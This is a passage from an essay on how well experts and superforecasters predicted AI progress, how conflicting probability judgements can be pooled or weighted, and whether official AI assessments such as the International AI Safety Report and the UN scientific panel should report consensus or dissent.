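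In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity, in which 169 domain experts and superforecasters made predictions on 172 questions. The institute also scored the predictions. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the results for the 38 questions with known outcomes, which were the ones with short deadlines. The table shows the probabilities each group gave to what happened on four questions about AI.

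| What happened | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

On every question, the experts gave the outcome two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the four results were independent, together they would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But all four came from the same surprise, the rapid improvement of language models, so they favour the experts by much less.

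Across all 38 questions, the experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, the experts more so. The experts' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 per kilogram and the superforecasters' was $4.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. For carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, the forecasts were 0.60 and 0.32 million tonnes a year, and the actual figure was 0.01. The experts may have expected faster progress in their own fields than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate.

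Both groups easily beat educated members of the public, but individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. This result is more believable because an institute that promotes forecasting had little reason to want it.

Todd's comparison from October 2026 covers more recent forecasts. He finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress most, and AI experts somewhat less. He considers the company leaders only a little too optimistic, and writes that a reader would have done well to assume that whatever they predicted for six months' time would happen in six to 18 months. But 18 months is three times as long as six, so "a little" understates the error at the upper end of that range.

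Much of Todd's evidence comes from LEAP, a panel he belongs to. He chose which forecasts to discuss and graded his own along with everyone else's. The table gives some of his examples.

| Question | Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath | Todd | 32% by end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro (programming) | Todd | 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
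| METR's 80% time horizon | Most forecasters | 3 hours by end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters | 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters | $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd's own forecasts for the two benchmarks were above average for the panel, so the typical forecast was even further off. But most of these forecasts were for the end of 2026, and he was writing in October. A forecast that is too low is proved wrong as soon as AI passes it, whereas one that is too high can't be proved wrong until the deadline. For example, Todd thinks his forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies may be too optimistic, but it was too early to tell. Anyone who counts mistakes before the deadline will therefore find too large a share of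 underestimates.

How accurate forecasters appear also depends on the choice of questions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examines a survey in which the median forecast was basically right on two benchmarks and fairly close on two more. It was far too low only on Cybench, a test of cybersecurity skills, where it missed by 20 percentage points. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* covers an older contest on the forecasting site Metaculus. Forecasters there underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and the number of relevant publications. They showed no bias when all the questions were pooled.

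*AI 2027* has also done well so far. Todd reports that events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario. At that pace, an event the scenario places two years after publication would happen after about 27 to 34 months. Todd's figures come from the AI Futures Project, whose members wrote the scenario and so were assessing their own forecast. Revenue has grown faster than they predicted. In the scenario, the largest AI company earns $38 billion a year by September 2026, but Anthropic was earning around $65 billion a year at that point.

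This is a good result for such a specific story. But the events people find hardest to believe, such as AI outperforming all humans at everything, come later in the scenario, so they can't be graded yet.

### What a good record can't show

The Forecasting Research Institute found that its more accurate forecasters did not have distinctive views about long-term risk. The correlations between accuracy on the 38 questions and beliefs about various risks by 2100 were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Knowing who had the best scores therefore would not have helped a reader decide whether to worry about human extinction.

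People who disagree about the distant future may expect much the same of the next few years, as in the dispute over *AI 2027*. Suppose one forecaster sees a 20% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, spread evenly over the period, and another sees a 0.1% chance. The first expects a risk of only a little over 1% by the end of 2030. If no catastrophe has happened by then, the first will have given that outcome a probability of almost 99% and the second almost 100%, so their accuracy scores will barely differ.

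Sarma and colleagues complain that the field has too few resolved forecasts to check people's confidence against. One way to avoid waiting for outcomes is to ask forecasters what a panel of experts will later conclude, but readers can easily mistake the answers for ordinary probabilities. After critics found an error in how the Forecasting Research Institute had presented a question of this kind, the institute revised both its first LEAP report and *Introducing LEAP*.

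Someone who correctly predicted the benchmark scores of 2026 might also have wrongly expected mass unemployment by now. Todd points out that he and most other forecasters were right to expect no large effects on employment or GDP so far. The superforecasters who gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning an Olympiad gold medal could still prove better at predicting its effects on the economy. Some evidence will come in 2030, when the institute can score the tournament's questions on labour-force participation and on the software industry's share of American GDP.

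Williams tries to give enthusiasts credit for their record without accepting all of their conclusions. On capabilities, he thinks the evidence favours the people he affectionately calls "crazy" over many of their critics. Besides the Olympiad result, he cites Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario for the years up to 2026, which has held up surprisingly well. Williams is also broadly sympathetic to what he calls responsible scepticism. Responsible sceptics accept that AI is improving rapidly and don't assume that human abilities depend on something no machine could replicate. But they doubt that superintelligence will transform the world within a few years. His first argument for this doubt is that such a transformation would be the largest and fastest in human history, and crazy things rarely happen.

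An enthusiast could reply that the same caution misled the superforecasters in 2022. No machine had then performed at gold-medal level in the Olympiad or solved a Millennium Prize problem, and both seem to have happened much earlier than most forecasters expected. Perhaps it is wrong to start from the assumption that "crazy things rarely happen" when forecasting AI, because in AI they keep happening.

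The reply is fairly persuasive about what AI will be able to do, but less so about the economy, because AI has not yet produced a comparable surprise there. It also relies only on the startling predictions that came true, and a fair test would include the ones that failed. But Williams knows of no conclusive argument for scepticism, his own included, and he thinks the possibility that the enthusiasts are right should weigh heavily in collective decisions.

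## When should conflicting judgements be combined, and how?

A reader who has found several trustworthy experts may still get different answers from them. The obvious next step is to average the answers. Suppose the right answer is 10 and three judges say 4, 8 and 15. Their average is 9, which is closer than any single judge's guess. Two judges guessed too low and one too high, so their errors partly cancelled.

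### What averaging guarantees

A little algebra shows how much the judges' disagreement helps. Let T be the truth, m the average of the estimates, and x one judge's estimate. That judge's error is the distance from the estimate to the average plus the distance from the average to the truth:

x − T = (x − m) + (m − T)

Squaring both sides gives

(x − T)² = (x − m)² + (m − T)² + 2(x − m)(m − T)

Now average this over all the judges. The last term disappears, because the distances above the average exactly balance those below it. Rearranging the rest gives

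(m − T)² = average of (x − T)² − average of (x − m)²

The squared error of the average equals the judges' mean squared error minus the variance of their estimates. In the example, the judges' squared errors are 36, 4 and 25, with a mean of 21.67. The squared distances of their estimates from the average, 9, are 25, 1 and 36, which gives a variance of 20.67. The difference is 1, which is the squared error of the average.

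The social scientist Scott Page calls this the diversity prediction theorem. Since a variance can't be negative, the squared error of the average is never larger than the judges' average squared error. *Wisdom of crowds* (2020) stresses that the theorem guarantees nothing more. If the three judges had said 10, 4 and 4, the average would have been 6, and the first judge alone would have done much better.

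For a given level of individual error, a panel's average is more accurate when its members disagree more, but adding disagreement can also raise individual error. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) accuses Page of wrongly concluding that a panel should contain as much disagreement as possible. Suppose the third judge says 27 instead of 15. The variance rises from 20.67 to 100.67, but the mean squared error rises more, from 21.67 to 109.67, so the squared error of the average rises from 1 to 9. An organiser who adds a crank to a panel on AI for the sake of balance will get more variance and probably a worse answer.

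### Two ways to average probabilities

Suppose one forecaster gives an event a 2% chance and another gives it 50%. The arithmetic mean is 26%. The other common method is to take the geometric mean of the odds. The odds are 1:49 and 1:1, so their geometric mean is the square root of 1/49 × 1, which is 1/7. Odds of 1:7 are a probability of 12.5%.

The arithmetic mean, or linear pool, is right if one of the forecasters has the correct model and we have no idea which. The probability is then equally likely to be 2% or 50%, which makes 26% overall. The geometric mean treats each forecast as a measurement of how strongly the evidence points one way, and averages the measurements. Moving from 50% down to 2% takes evidence of 49 to 1, so the more confident forecaster has more influence.

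Each method also has a convenient property that the other lacks. Suppose both forecasters see evidence that is three times as likely if the event will happen as if it won't. With the geometric mean, the pooled forecast becomes 30% whether they update before or after pooling. With the arithmetic mean, it becomes 40% if they update first and 51% if they pool first. But the arithmetic mean preserves totals. If the event could happen in either of two years, and each forecaster splits their probability equally between them, the arithmetic mean gives 13% for each year, which adds up to the original 26%. The geometric mean gives about 5.5% for each year, which adds up to 11% instead of the original 12.5%.

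The choice of average matters most when someone is very confident. In the Forecasting Research Institute's study of AI risk, the concerned group finished with a median of 20% for an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the sceptics with 0.12%. The arithmetic mean of these is about 10%, while the geometric mean of the odds corresponds to a probability of 1.7%. A newspaper could report either as the experts' average. A single forecast of exactly 0% would make the geometric mean zero, however many people disagreed.

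### Pushing the pooled forecast further

Both methods give an answer between the two forecasts, but the right answer is sometimes outside that range. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) gives the example of two experts forecasting whether a coin of unknown bias will land heads tomorrow. Before seeing any flips, both say 50%. If both see the same flip come up heads, each should move to 2/3, and the right pooled forecast is also 2/3. If each sees a different flip come up heads, each should still move to 2/3, but the pooled forecast should be 3/4 because together they have seen two heads.

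Forecasters call the correction extremizing. The usual method raises the pooled odds to a power greater than one. In the second coin example, the pooled odds are 2:1, and a power of about 1.6 turns them into the correct 3:1. In the first example, any power other than one would make the forecast worse. The right correction therefore depends on how much of the experts' evidence is separate. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (Satopää and Ungar, 2015) argues more generally that a weighted average of forecasts doesn't behave like a forecast based on all the forecasters' separate information.

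The method has done well in forecasting tournaments. In *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (2014), Satopää and colleagues tested a version of it on predictions of 69 geopolitical events by more than 1,300 people, and it beat several widely used ways of pooling. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) partly explains why. In its model of forecasters with different information, moving the pooled forecast slightly towards 0 or 1 is more likely to improve it than to harm it.

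An average of AI forecasts is a poor candidate for a large push towards 0% or 100%. Most forecasters have read the same benchmark results, so their evidence overlaps heavily. Analysts in a forecasting tournament can use hundreds of resolved questions to find how large a push works best, but nobody can do this for forecasts about 2100.

It can even be unclear whether to push a pooled forecast up or down. Suppose two experts begin at 1%, see independent evidence, and both move up to 5%. A rule that pushes low probabilities towards zero would lower their pooled forecast. But each expert found evidence that multiplied the odds by about five, and combining both pieces of evidence gives about 22%. Satopää and Ungar recommend pushing away from the starting average instead of away from 50%. People disagree about the starting probability of a catastrophe caused by AI, so they could also disagree about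 whether a pooled 5% is too high or too low.

### How many judges are there really?

Averaging helps much less when judges tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose n judges are equally accurate and the correlation between any two judges' errors is ρ. If the variance of one judge's error is σ², the variance of the average's error is

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

With m independent judges it would be σ² / m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent judges:

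m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If ρ is 0, then m equals n. Twenty judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 count as 20 / 10.5, or about 1.9. A thousand would count as 1.998, and no number of them could count as more than 2, because m can never exceed 1/ρ. Two judges with unrelated errors are therefore worth more than any crowd whose errors have a correlation of 0.5. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) derives limits of this kind.

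Suppose one equally accurate judge with independent errors joins the twenty. If everyone gets the same weight, the effective number rises only from 1.9 to 2.1, because the new judge has just 1/21 of the weight. If the new judge gets about a third of the weight, it rises to 2.9. Equal weights therefore waste most of what an independent judge adds. This is a good argument for assigning weights to schools of thought instead of counting their members.

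ρ is hard to estimate because it measures how judges' errors go together, and we can't identify errors without knowing the right answers. Agreement alone isn't enough, since accurate judges agree too. Statisticians have found few experts with strongly correlated errors in the panels that Cooke's method uses (described below), though those panels mostly dealt with subjects such as engineering and public health. AI forecasters' errors are probably more correlated, as their underestimates of benchmark scores suggest, but nobody knows by how much. The value of ρ matters because twenty judges count as about 7 if it is 0.1 and as 1.2 if it is 0.8.

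Shared errors also make a pooled forecast look more certain than it should. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of 50 years of research, notes that if experts are overconfident and hardly differ from one another, averaging their probability distributions may leave the result overconfident.

### Weighting experts by their performance

The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method that makes experts earn their weights. Analysts have used it on nuclear safety, food poisoning and the long eruption on Montserrat, and *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment* applies it to melting ice. It works like this:

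1. The analyst collects calibration questions from the experts' own field. The analyst knows the answers, or soon will, and the experts don't. One panel had to estimate how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef tested positive for salmonella in 2016.
2. For each question, an expert gives a low value, a middle value and a high value. The expert should think there is a 5% chance that the truth is below the low value, a 50% chance that it is below the middle one, and a 95% chance that it is below the high one.
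3. The analyst scores calibration. Over 20 questions, a well-calibrated expert should see about 1 answer fall below the low value, 9 between low and middle, 9 between middle and high, and 1 above the high value. The score is a p-value, roughly the chance that a well-calibrated expert would miss this pattern by at least as much.
4. The analyst scores informativeness, which is higher for experts who concentrate their probability in a narrow range.
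5. An expert's weight is proportional to calibration times informativeness. Experts whose calibration is below a cut-off get no weight, and the analyst sets the cut-off where the combined forecast scores best on the calibration questions.
6. The analyst uses the weights to average the experts' probability distributions on the questions that nobody can answer yet.

Calibration usually affects an expert's weight far more than informativeness does. If the true answers to 20 questions fall 2, 8, 8 and 2 across the four intervals set by an expert's quantiles, the expert gets a calibration score of about 0.62. If they fall 5, 5, 5 and 5, half are outside the expert's range and the score is about 0.00014. Even if the second expert is twice as informative, the first gets over 2,000 times the weight.

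Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, examined 49 studies with 530 experts. About three quarters of the experts failed a standard statistical test of calibration. The researchers weighted experts by their performance on 80% of each study's calibration questions, then tested the combined forecasts on the rest. Performance weighting beat equal weighting in 42 of the 49 studies. Its forecasts were slightly less well calibrated than those from equal weighting, but much more informative.

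The researchers also tested whether the differences between experts were just luck. They randomly swapped answers between the members of each panel 1,000 times. If luck explained everything, a panel's average calibration should have landed in the top 5% of the shuffled results in two or three of the 49 studies. It did so in 20, which shows that some experts are better than others at judging their own uncertainty.

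These results deserve some caution, partly because Cooke was testing his own method. An earlier comparison found that performance weights beat equal weights in 44 of 45 cases. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) objects that this comparison reused the questions that had set the weights, and that it judged success by the same formula the method tries to maximise. The newer test no longer reuses those questions, but it still judges success by that formula.

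The 2020 paper also measures how close the combined forecast's middle value came to the truth, which the formula doesn't reward. Averaging the experts' middle values typically gave errors 1.65 times as large as those of the best performance-weighted forecast, and 1.46 times as large as those from averaging the experts' whole distributions with equal weights. Most of the improvement therefore came from asking for distributions and combining them. Weighting by performance reduced the remaining error by only about 12%. On the beef question, the average of the experts' middle values was 533, while both combined distributions had middle values close to the true answer of 200.

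*A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (Williams, Wilson and Wilson, 2020) cites research consistent with this, in which equal weights did about as well as other weights or only slightly worse. Equal weights also need no calibration questions, which can take a lot of work to find.

The weights can be unstable too. In a 2018 ice-sheet study with 20 experts and 16 calibration questions, Cooke and colleagues set the weights using every possible subset of 13 questions. Eight experts received weight at least once, and seven of them had either all the weight or none, depending on which three questions were left out.

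More questions help only if they are different enough. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) shows that the usual score assumes independent questions. If ten questions concern oil prices and an unexpected war doubles the price, a good expert may miss all ten. In Calleo's simulations, a test that should reject 5% of well-calibrated experts rejected up to 68%. Calleo also estimates that sets of 18 to 21 questions in three real studies contained only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones.

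Applying Cooke's method to AI would raise this problem immediately. Twenty questions about next year's benchmarks would mostly test whether an expert had guessed the pace of progress in language models. The method could still identify people who claim far too much certainty about the next year or two, but like any short-term record, it would be a poor guide to whose forecasts for the 2040s to trust.

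### When experts disagree about how the world works

The methods so far assume that the experts' forecasts should be combined. Keith (1996), in *When is it appropriate to combine expert judgments?*, argued that they often shouldn't be when experts hold different models of the subject, because the share of experts who believe a model is not the probability that the model is right.

The engineer Granger Morgan, who has interviewed many climate and energy experts, agrees. In *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, he explains that he chooses experts to cover all the main views in a field instead of a representative sample, so counting how many of them hold each view is meaningless. If an organiser invites three people who expect AI to improve itself rapidly and one who doesn't, equal weights favour the first view by three to one only because of who was invited. Morgan thinks it is generally better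 to show the range of judgements, since a combined distribution may not adequately represent what anyone believes.

He objects most firmly to feeding combined judgements into a model whose output isn't proportional to its inputs. For example, suppose one economist expects AI to become able to do 80% of office tasks, and firms to use it for 25% of those. Another expects 25% and 80%. Both conclude that AI will do 20% of office tasks. If an analyst averages each input first, both inputs become 52.5% and the model gives about 28%, even though the economists agreed on 20%. Running the model separately for each expert avoids this.

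Averages can also lead to bad plans. Suppose a government wants to retrain office workers whose jobs AI takes over. The fast model predicts most job losses in 2029, and the slow model predicts them in 2049. The average is 2039, so the government schedules a large programme for 2038. The programme arrives nine years late if the fast model is right. If the slow model is right, it trains people eleven years too early, and much of what they learn is out of date when they need it.

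The table compares this plan with three others, using invented figures for the share of displaced workers who get useful help in time.

| Plan | Fast model is right | Slow model is right |
|---|---|---|
| Large programme in 2028 | 80% | 10% |
| Large programme in 2038 | 5% | 10% |
| Large programme in 2048 | 0% | 80% |
| Small permanent programme that can expand quickly | 60% | 60% |

The plan for the average date is nearly useless in both cases. The permanent programme beats it whichever model is right, so the plan cannot be the best choice, whatever probabilities are given to the two models. A minister who heard only "2039" would have had no reason to consider a programme that can expand.

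A better report would describe both models, state what follows from each, and give each a probability. The linear pool preserves some of this information if the analyst publishes the whole distribution, which would have peaks around 2029 and 2049, but loses it if someone reduces the two peaks to one date.

### A decision still needs weights

Someone who objects to combining judgements still has to say what the minister should do. She can't run every programme at once, and whichever plan she picks makes sense only under some probabilities. If the assessors won't give any, she or her staff will have to guess them, and they probably know less than the assessors.

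This is a good reply to anyone who would only list the models, but it is less damaging to Keith and Morgan, because experts can give probabilities to models without first averaging their forecasts. Morgan describes a study of the cancer risk from formaldehyde in which John Evans and colleagues asked experts how likely each of several rival biological models was to be correct. The results show how much of the disagreement is about which model is right and how much is about what follows from each.

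The minister may not need a precise probability either. Let p be the probability of the fast model. On average, the 2028 programme helps (10 + 70p)% of displaced workers, the 2048 programme helps (80 − 80p)%, and the permanent programme helps 60%. The permanent programme is therefore the best of the four whenever p is between 25% and about 71%. Two experts who put p at 30% and 70% would recommend the same plan, but two who put it at 20% and 30% would recommend different ones. It is therefore worth checking whether the difference between the experts' probabilities affects the decision before working out how to combine them.

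## Should an official assessment speak with one voice?

Ministers rarely collect experts' probabilities themselves. They usually rely on an official assessment, a summary of the evidence that a group of experts writes for governments or an international body. These experts disagree too, so someone has to decide how much of their disagreement to report. AI has two international assessments of this kind, the International AI Safety Report and the work of a new United Nations panel.

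### The International AI Safety Report

Governments asked for the report at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in 2023, and the UK commissioned the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to chair it. The rules in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) give him the final say on the report's scope, writers and exact wording. Governments and international organisations nominate an expert panel, which comments on drafts. The chair tries to bring the panel to a consensus and settles the matter himself if he can't. Members who still object to the near-final text can have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix.

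The UK government wrote these rules for the first report, which appeared as an interim version in May 2024 and in full in January 2025. The interim version recorded an objection from Ireland's panel member, who worried that its language made humanity's outlook seem bleak whatever anyone did. Global Relay's *First international AI safety report says our choices and judgment are key* reports that the contributors admitted in the full version that they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major".

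Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the second edition in February. Outside specialists reviewed early drafts, followed by the panel, senior advisers, and representatives of companies and civil society. The writers then used the comments where they thought it appropriate. The contributors held very different views. The writers included Kapoor and Tom Davidson, who has argued that AI could rapidly improve itself, and Narayanan was a senior adviser. The edition has no separate section for dissent, but it carries a disclaimer that it doesn't necessarily represent the views of any contributor, including the chair.

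Bengio and colleagues write that progress up to 2030 could plausibly "slow or plateau", "continue at current rates" or "accelerate dramatically". Readers can learn from this that the future is uncertain, but not whether the experts disagree about it. The sentence would be a fair summary whether 30 experts each thought the three outcomes equally likely, or ten were sure of a slowdown, ten of steady progress and ten of an acceleration. In the second case, a minister would want to know who was in each group and why they were so sure.

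Other parts of the edition are more specific. It uses scenarios from the OECD and forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute. According to Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* (2026), a passage on jobs reports that some researchers expect new jobs to make up for those lost, while others expect widespread adoption to reduce both employment and wages.

The United States had a panel member for the 2025 edition but is not among the 29 countries on the 2026 list, and the report gives no reason. According to the Inquirer, the Trump administration said it opposed the UN panel because it would not cede authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian governments might influence, and because it thought the UN had not been transparent about how it chose the members. The administration may have had similar worries about the safety report, but these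 objections were to a different body.

### The United Nations panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026) reports that the assembly approved the panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. Members serve in a personal capacity, and two of them are American.

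The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) requires members to disclose conflicts of interest but contains no rule on voting or dissent. The omission was partly deliberate. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* explains that governments couldn't agree on detailed principles, so they adopted a vague resolution that left the procedures undefined. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* had suggested letting an advisory council add dissenting footnotes and change the wording by a two-thirds vote.

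The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) describes its mandate as documenting both scientific consensus and disagreements. It presents its first output, a preliminary report published in July 2026, as "a broad consensus among its members" and adds that no member is expected to endorse every point.

That disclaimer could cover very different situations. Suppose the report contains 200 findings and each of the 40 members rejects ten of them, which makes 400 objections. If the objections are spread evenly across the report, only two people reject each finding. If the objections fall evenly on just 20 findings, half the panel rejects each of those. Readers can't tell which case is closer to the truth.

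The panel reports that AI capabilities are improving rapidly, and in some areas at an accelerating rate. It cites research showing that the length of certain software tasks AI can complete doubles every four to seven months. Over two years, that length would grow about 11-fold at the slower rate and 64-fold at the faster one.

Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) complain in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the panel has not shown how it secures its independence. The United Nations' *FAQ* does state that the UN does not review or approve the findings. But the panel is not very independent of the International AI Safety Report. Bengio chairs the report and co-chairs the panel, and two of the report's senior advisers, Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir, sit on the panel. Agreement between the two assessments is therefore weaker evidence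 than agreement between two separate groups would be.

Both assessments warn of an "evidence dilemma", but they describe it differently. Bengio and colleagues say that governments that act too early may entrench ineffective rules, while those that wait may leave people unprotected. The UN panel's executive summary mentions only the danger that the evidence will arrive too late.

### The case for a single voice

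António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, told the panel's first meeting that its work would help decision-makers move "from competing claims to shared facts", according to the United Nations' *Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) likewise considers a shared, science-based understanding an important first step towards collective action. If every delegation brings its own experts to a negotiation, the delegates may spend their time arguing about what AI can do and never decide how to respond.

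A shared text is also harder to cherry-pick. If an assessment lists 20 experts' separate forecasts, a company can quote whichever one suits it, but to reject a range that all 20 agreed on, it has to explain why they are all wrong.

Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, makes the most detailed case for consensus in this field. He thinks the International AI Safety Report gathers evidence very well, but he thought no institution was getting scientists to agree on what the evidence shows. (He wrote before the UN panel existed.) He wants NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference with over 16,000 in-person attendees in 2024, to build that agreement. It could start with a permanent working group, public debates, and surveys before and after the conference.

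His model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Its authors meet repeatedly and look for reasoned agreement instead of voting. If they can't agree, they can describe alternative interpretations and express their uncertainty in standard terms, such as "likely" for a probability of at least 66%. Governments edit the summary line by line, but the scientists can veto any change that misrepresents the science. After approving the summary, governments aren't supposed to reopen it in climate negotiations.

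Bommasani doesn't expect AI researchers to agree on everything, and suggests they start with questions such as which tests of AI are trustworthy and whether laws should apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. This seems realistic, since two people can agree that a test is badly designed even if they disagree about superintelligence. Neutrality may be harder, because NeurIPS depends heavily on funding from the AI industry. Bommasani thinks the conference can manage this as it manages conflicts of interest in peer review. But a reviewer with a conflict can pass the paper to someone else, and a conference can't easily withdraw from its relationship with its main funders.

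### The case against

Daniel Sarewitz argued in *The Voice of Science: Let's Agree to Disagree* (2011) that the discussions behind a consensus report resemble politics more than science. Scientists make progress by challenging what their colleagues believe, and he thinks they would help politicians more by setting out the widest range of plausible interpretations.

Andy Stirling's *Keep It Complex* (2010) compares 63 studies of the health and environmental risks of different ways of producing energy. Individual studies tended to give narrow ranges, which made their results look precise, but the results differed so much between studies that together they gave policymakers no clear ranking. Stirling recommends "plural and conditional" advice, in which experts present several reasonable conclusions along with the assumptions behind each. His example also weakens the argument about cherry-picking,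 because a lobbyist can still quote the most convenient of the 63 studies even if a committee publishes a single figure.

In *Should We Aim for Consensus?* (2010), John Beatty and Alfred Moore question whether unanimity should reassure us. If each of ten panel members independently has a 90% chance of accepting a well-supported finding, all ten will accept it only about 35% of the time. If they unanimously accept every finding in a long report, they have probably persuaded each other or given in. Beatty and Moore prefer that members agree to let a statement stand as the group's position even if some of them personally reject it. Outsiders then learn that the group heard the objections and that even the objectors think the statement should stand.

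These arguments are weaker where scientists agree. Nearly all climate scientists accept that people are warming the planet, and an assessment that gave the few doubters equal space would mislead its readers. Forecasts about AI agree far less, and politicians have sometimes overlooked this.

In May 2023, many prominent researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety declaring that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Less than two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres responded that scientists and experts had declared AI an existential threat "on par with the risk of nuclear war". Fisher and Severini (2025) describe this response in *Making AI Inevitable* and object that he presented the statement as the uniform assessment of experts, who were deeply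 divided over whether advanced AI would be harmful and whether it would transform society at all.

They are right, because a list of signatures shows who agrees with a statement but not how many people declined to sign it. Guterres also exaggerated the statement, since two risks can both deserve priority without being equally large. Fisher and Severini go further and argue that the dispute over whether AI will transform society depends mainly on beliefs about history and technological change. If so, a panel of only computer scientists would lack some of the relevant expertise, even if all its members agreed.

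### The sea-level range of 2007

The IPCC is the usual model for an AI panel, but one of its best-known projections shows how seeking agreement can mislead. In 2007 it projected that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s, compared with the end of the 20th century. Its previous report, in 2001, had given a range of 9 to 88 centimetres by 2100. A reader comparing them could have concluded that scientists had ruled out the worst outcomes.

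Satellites had recently shown that some of the glaciers carrying ice from Greenland and Antarctica into the sea were speeding up. The models of the time couldn't reproduce this, so the assessment left future rapid changes in ice flow out of its range for sea-level rise. It included only a contribution at the rate observed from 1993 to 2003. It did say that the upper figures would rise by another 10 to 20 centimetres if this contribution grew in line with global temperature. It also warned that larger values couldn't be excluded and that too little was known to give an upper limit. But a reader could easily remember the range's top figure of 59 centimetres and forget the warning.

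Michael Oppenheimer and three colleagues criticised the range that year in *The Limits of Consensus*. They argued that the IPCC's emphasis on consensus had favoured the outcomes its authors could agree to quantify and so played down more extreme ones. They wanted the IPCC to give more attention to what its models left out, partly by asking experts for their own judgements of the uncertainty.

The IPCC had a reasonable defence of its 2007 report. Nobody had a reliable figure for the ice loss it had left out, and an invented upper limit could have been badly wrong. But in 2021 the IPCC handled the problem better. It gave a likely range of 63 to 101 centimetres by 2100 for very high emissions, and added separately that it couldn't rule out a rise approaching 2 metres. A town could plan for the likely range when it builds a sea wall, because it can raise the wall later, and for 2 metres when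 it builds something it can't move, such as a power station.

The 2026 AI Safety Report's statement about progress has almost the opposite fault. It includes the extreme possibility of a dramatic acceleration but doesn't indicate how likely that is.

### The dissents on Iraq

American intelligence agencies have long recorded dissent by name. In their October 2002 joint estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes, most agencies judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme and would probably have a weapon before the end of the decade. The State Department's intelligence bureau wrote in a separate passage that the evidence did not add up to a compelling case.

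A central piece of evidence was that Iraq had tried to buy thousands of high-strength aluminium tubes. Most agencies thought the tubes were for centrifuges, which enrich uranium. The Department of Energy, which had the government's leading centrifuge experts, thought they were probably for something else. The State Department's bureau accepted this judgement and thought the tubes were more likely to be for artillery rockets. But other evidence led the Department of Energy to agree with the majority that Iraq was restarting its nuclear programme.

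A count of the agencies would therefore have misled readers. It would have shown a clear majority in favour of the centrifuge theory, but not that the people who knew most about centrifuges rejected it. Readers who saw the dissents could ask which agency was in the best position to judge.

After the invasion, inspectors found no active nuclear programme and concluded that the tubes were for rockets. Air Force intelligence was also right to doubt that Iraq had built its small drones mainly to spread chemical and biological agents. But the dissents didn't cover every mistake. The State Department's bureau had not objected to the majority's mistaken belief that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons.

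The dissents also did little to change the decision. The public version of the estimate, released a few days later, didn't name the dissenting agencies and mentioned only that some specialists disagreed about the tubes. Members of Congress could read the classified version before voting to authorise the war, but The Washington Post later reported that no more than six senators had read beyond its five-page summary. Even in the full document, the State Department's comment that claims about Iraq seeking uranium in Africa were "highly dubious" appeared about 60 pages away from the claims.

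### What dissent adds

Dissent can warn readers that a conclusion may be wrong, and it can also keep a rejected idea under consideration long enough for someone to test it properly. The philosopher Kevin Zollman modelled this second effect in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007). In a simplified version, doctors have an old treatment that they know works for 50% of patients and a new one that works for 55%, though they don't know the 55% figure. Each doctor uses whichever treatment currently looks better, then updates their beliefs by Bayes' theorem, using their own results and those of the doctors they are in contact with.

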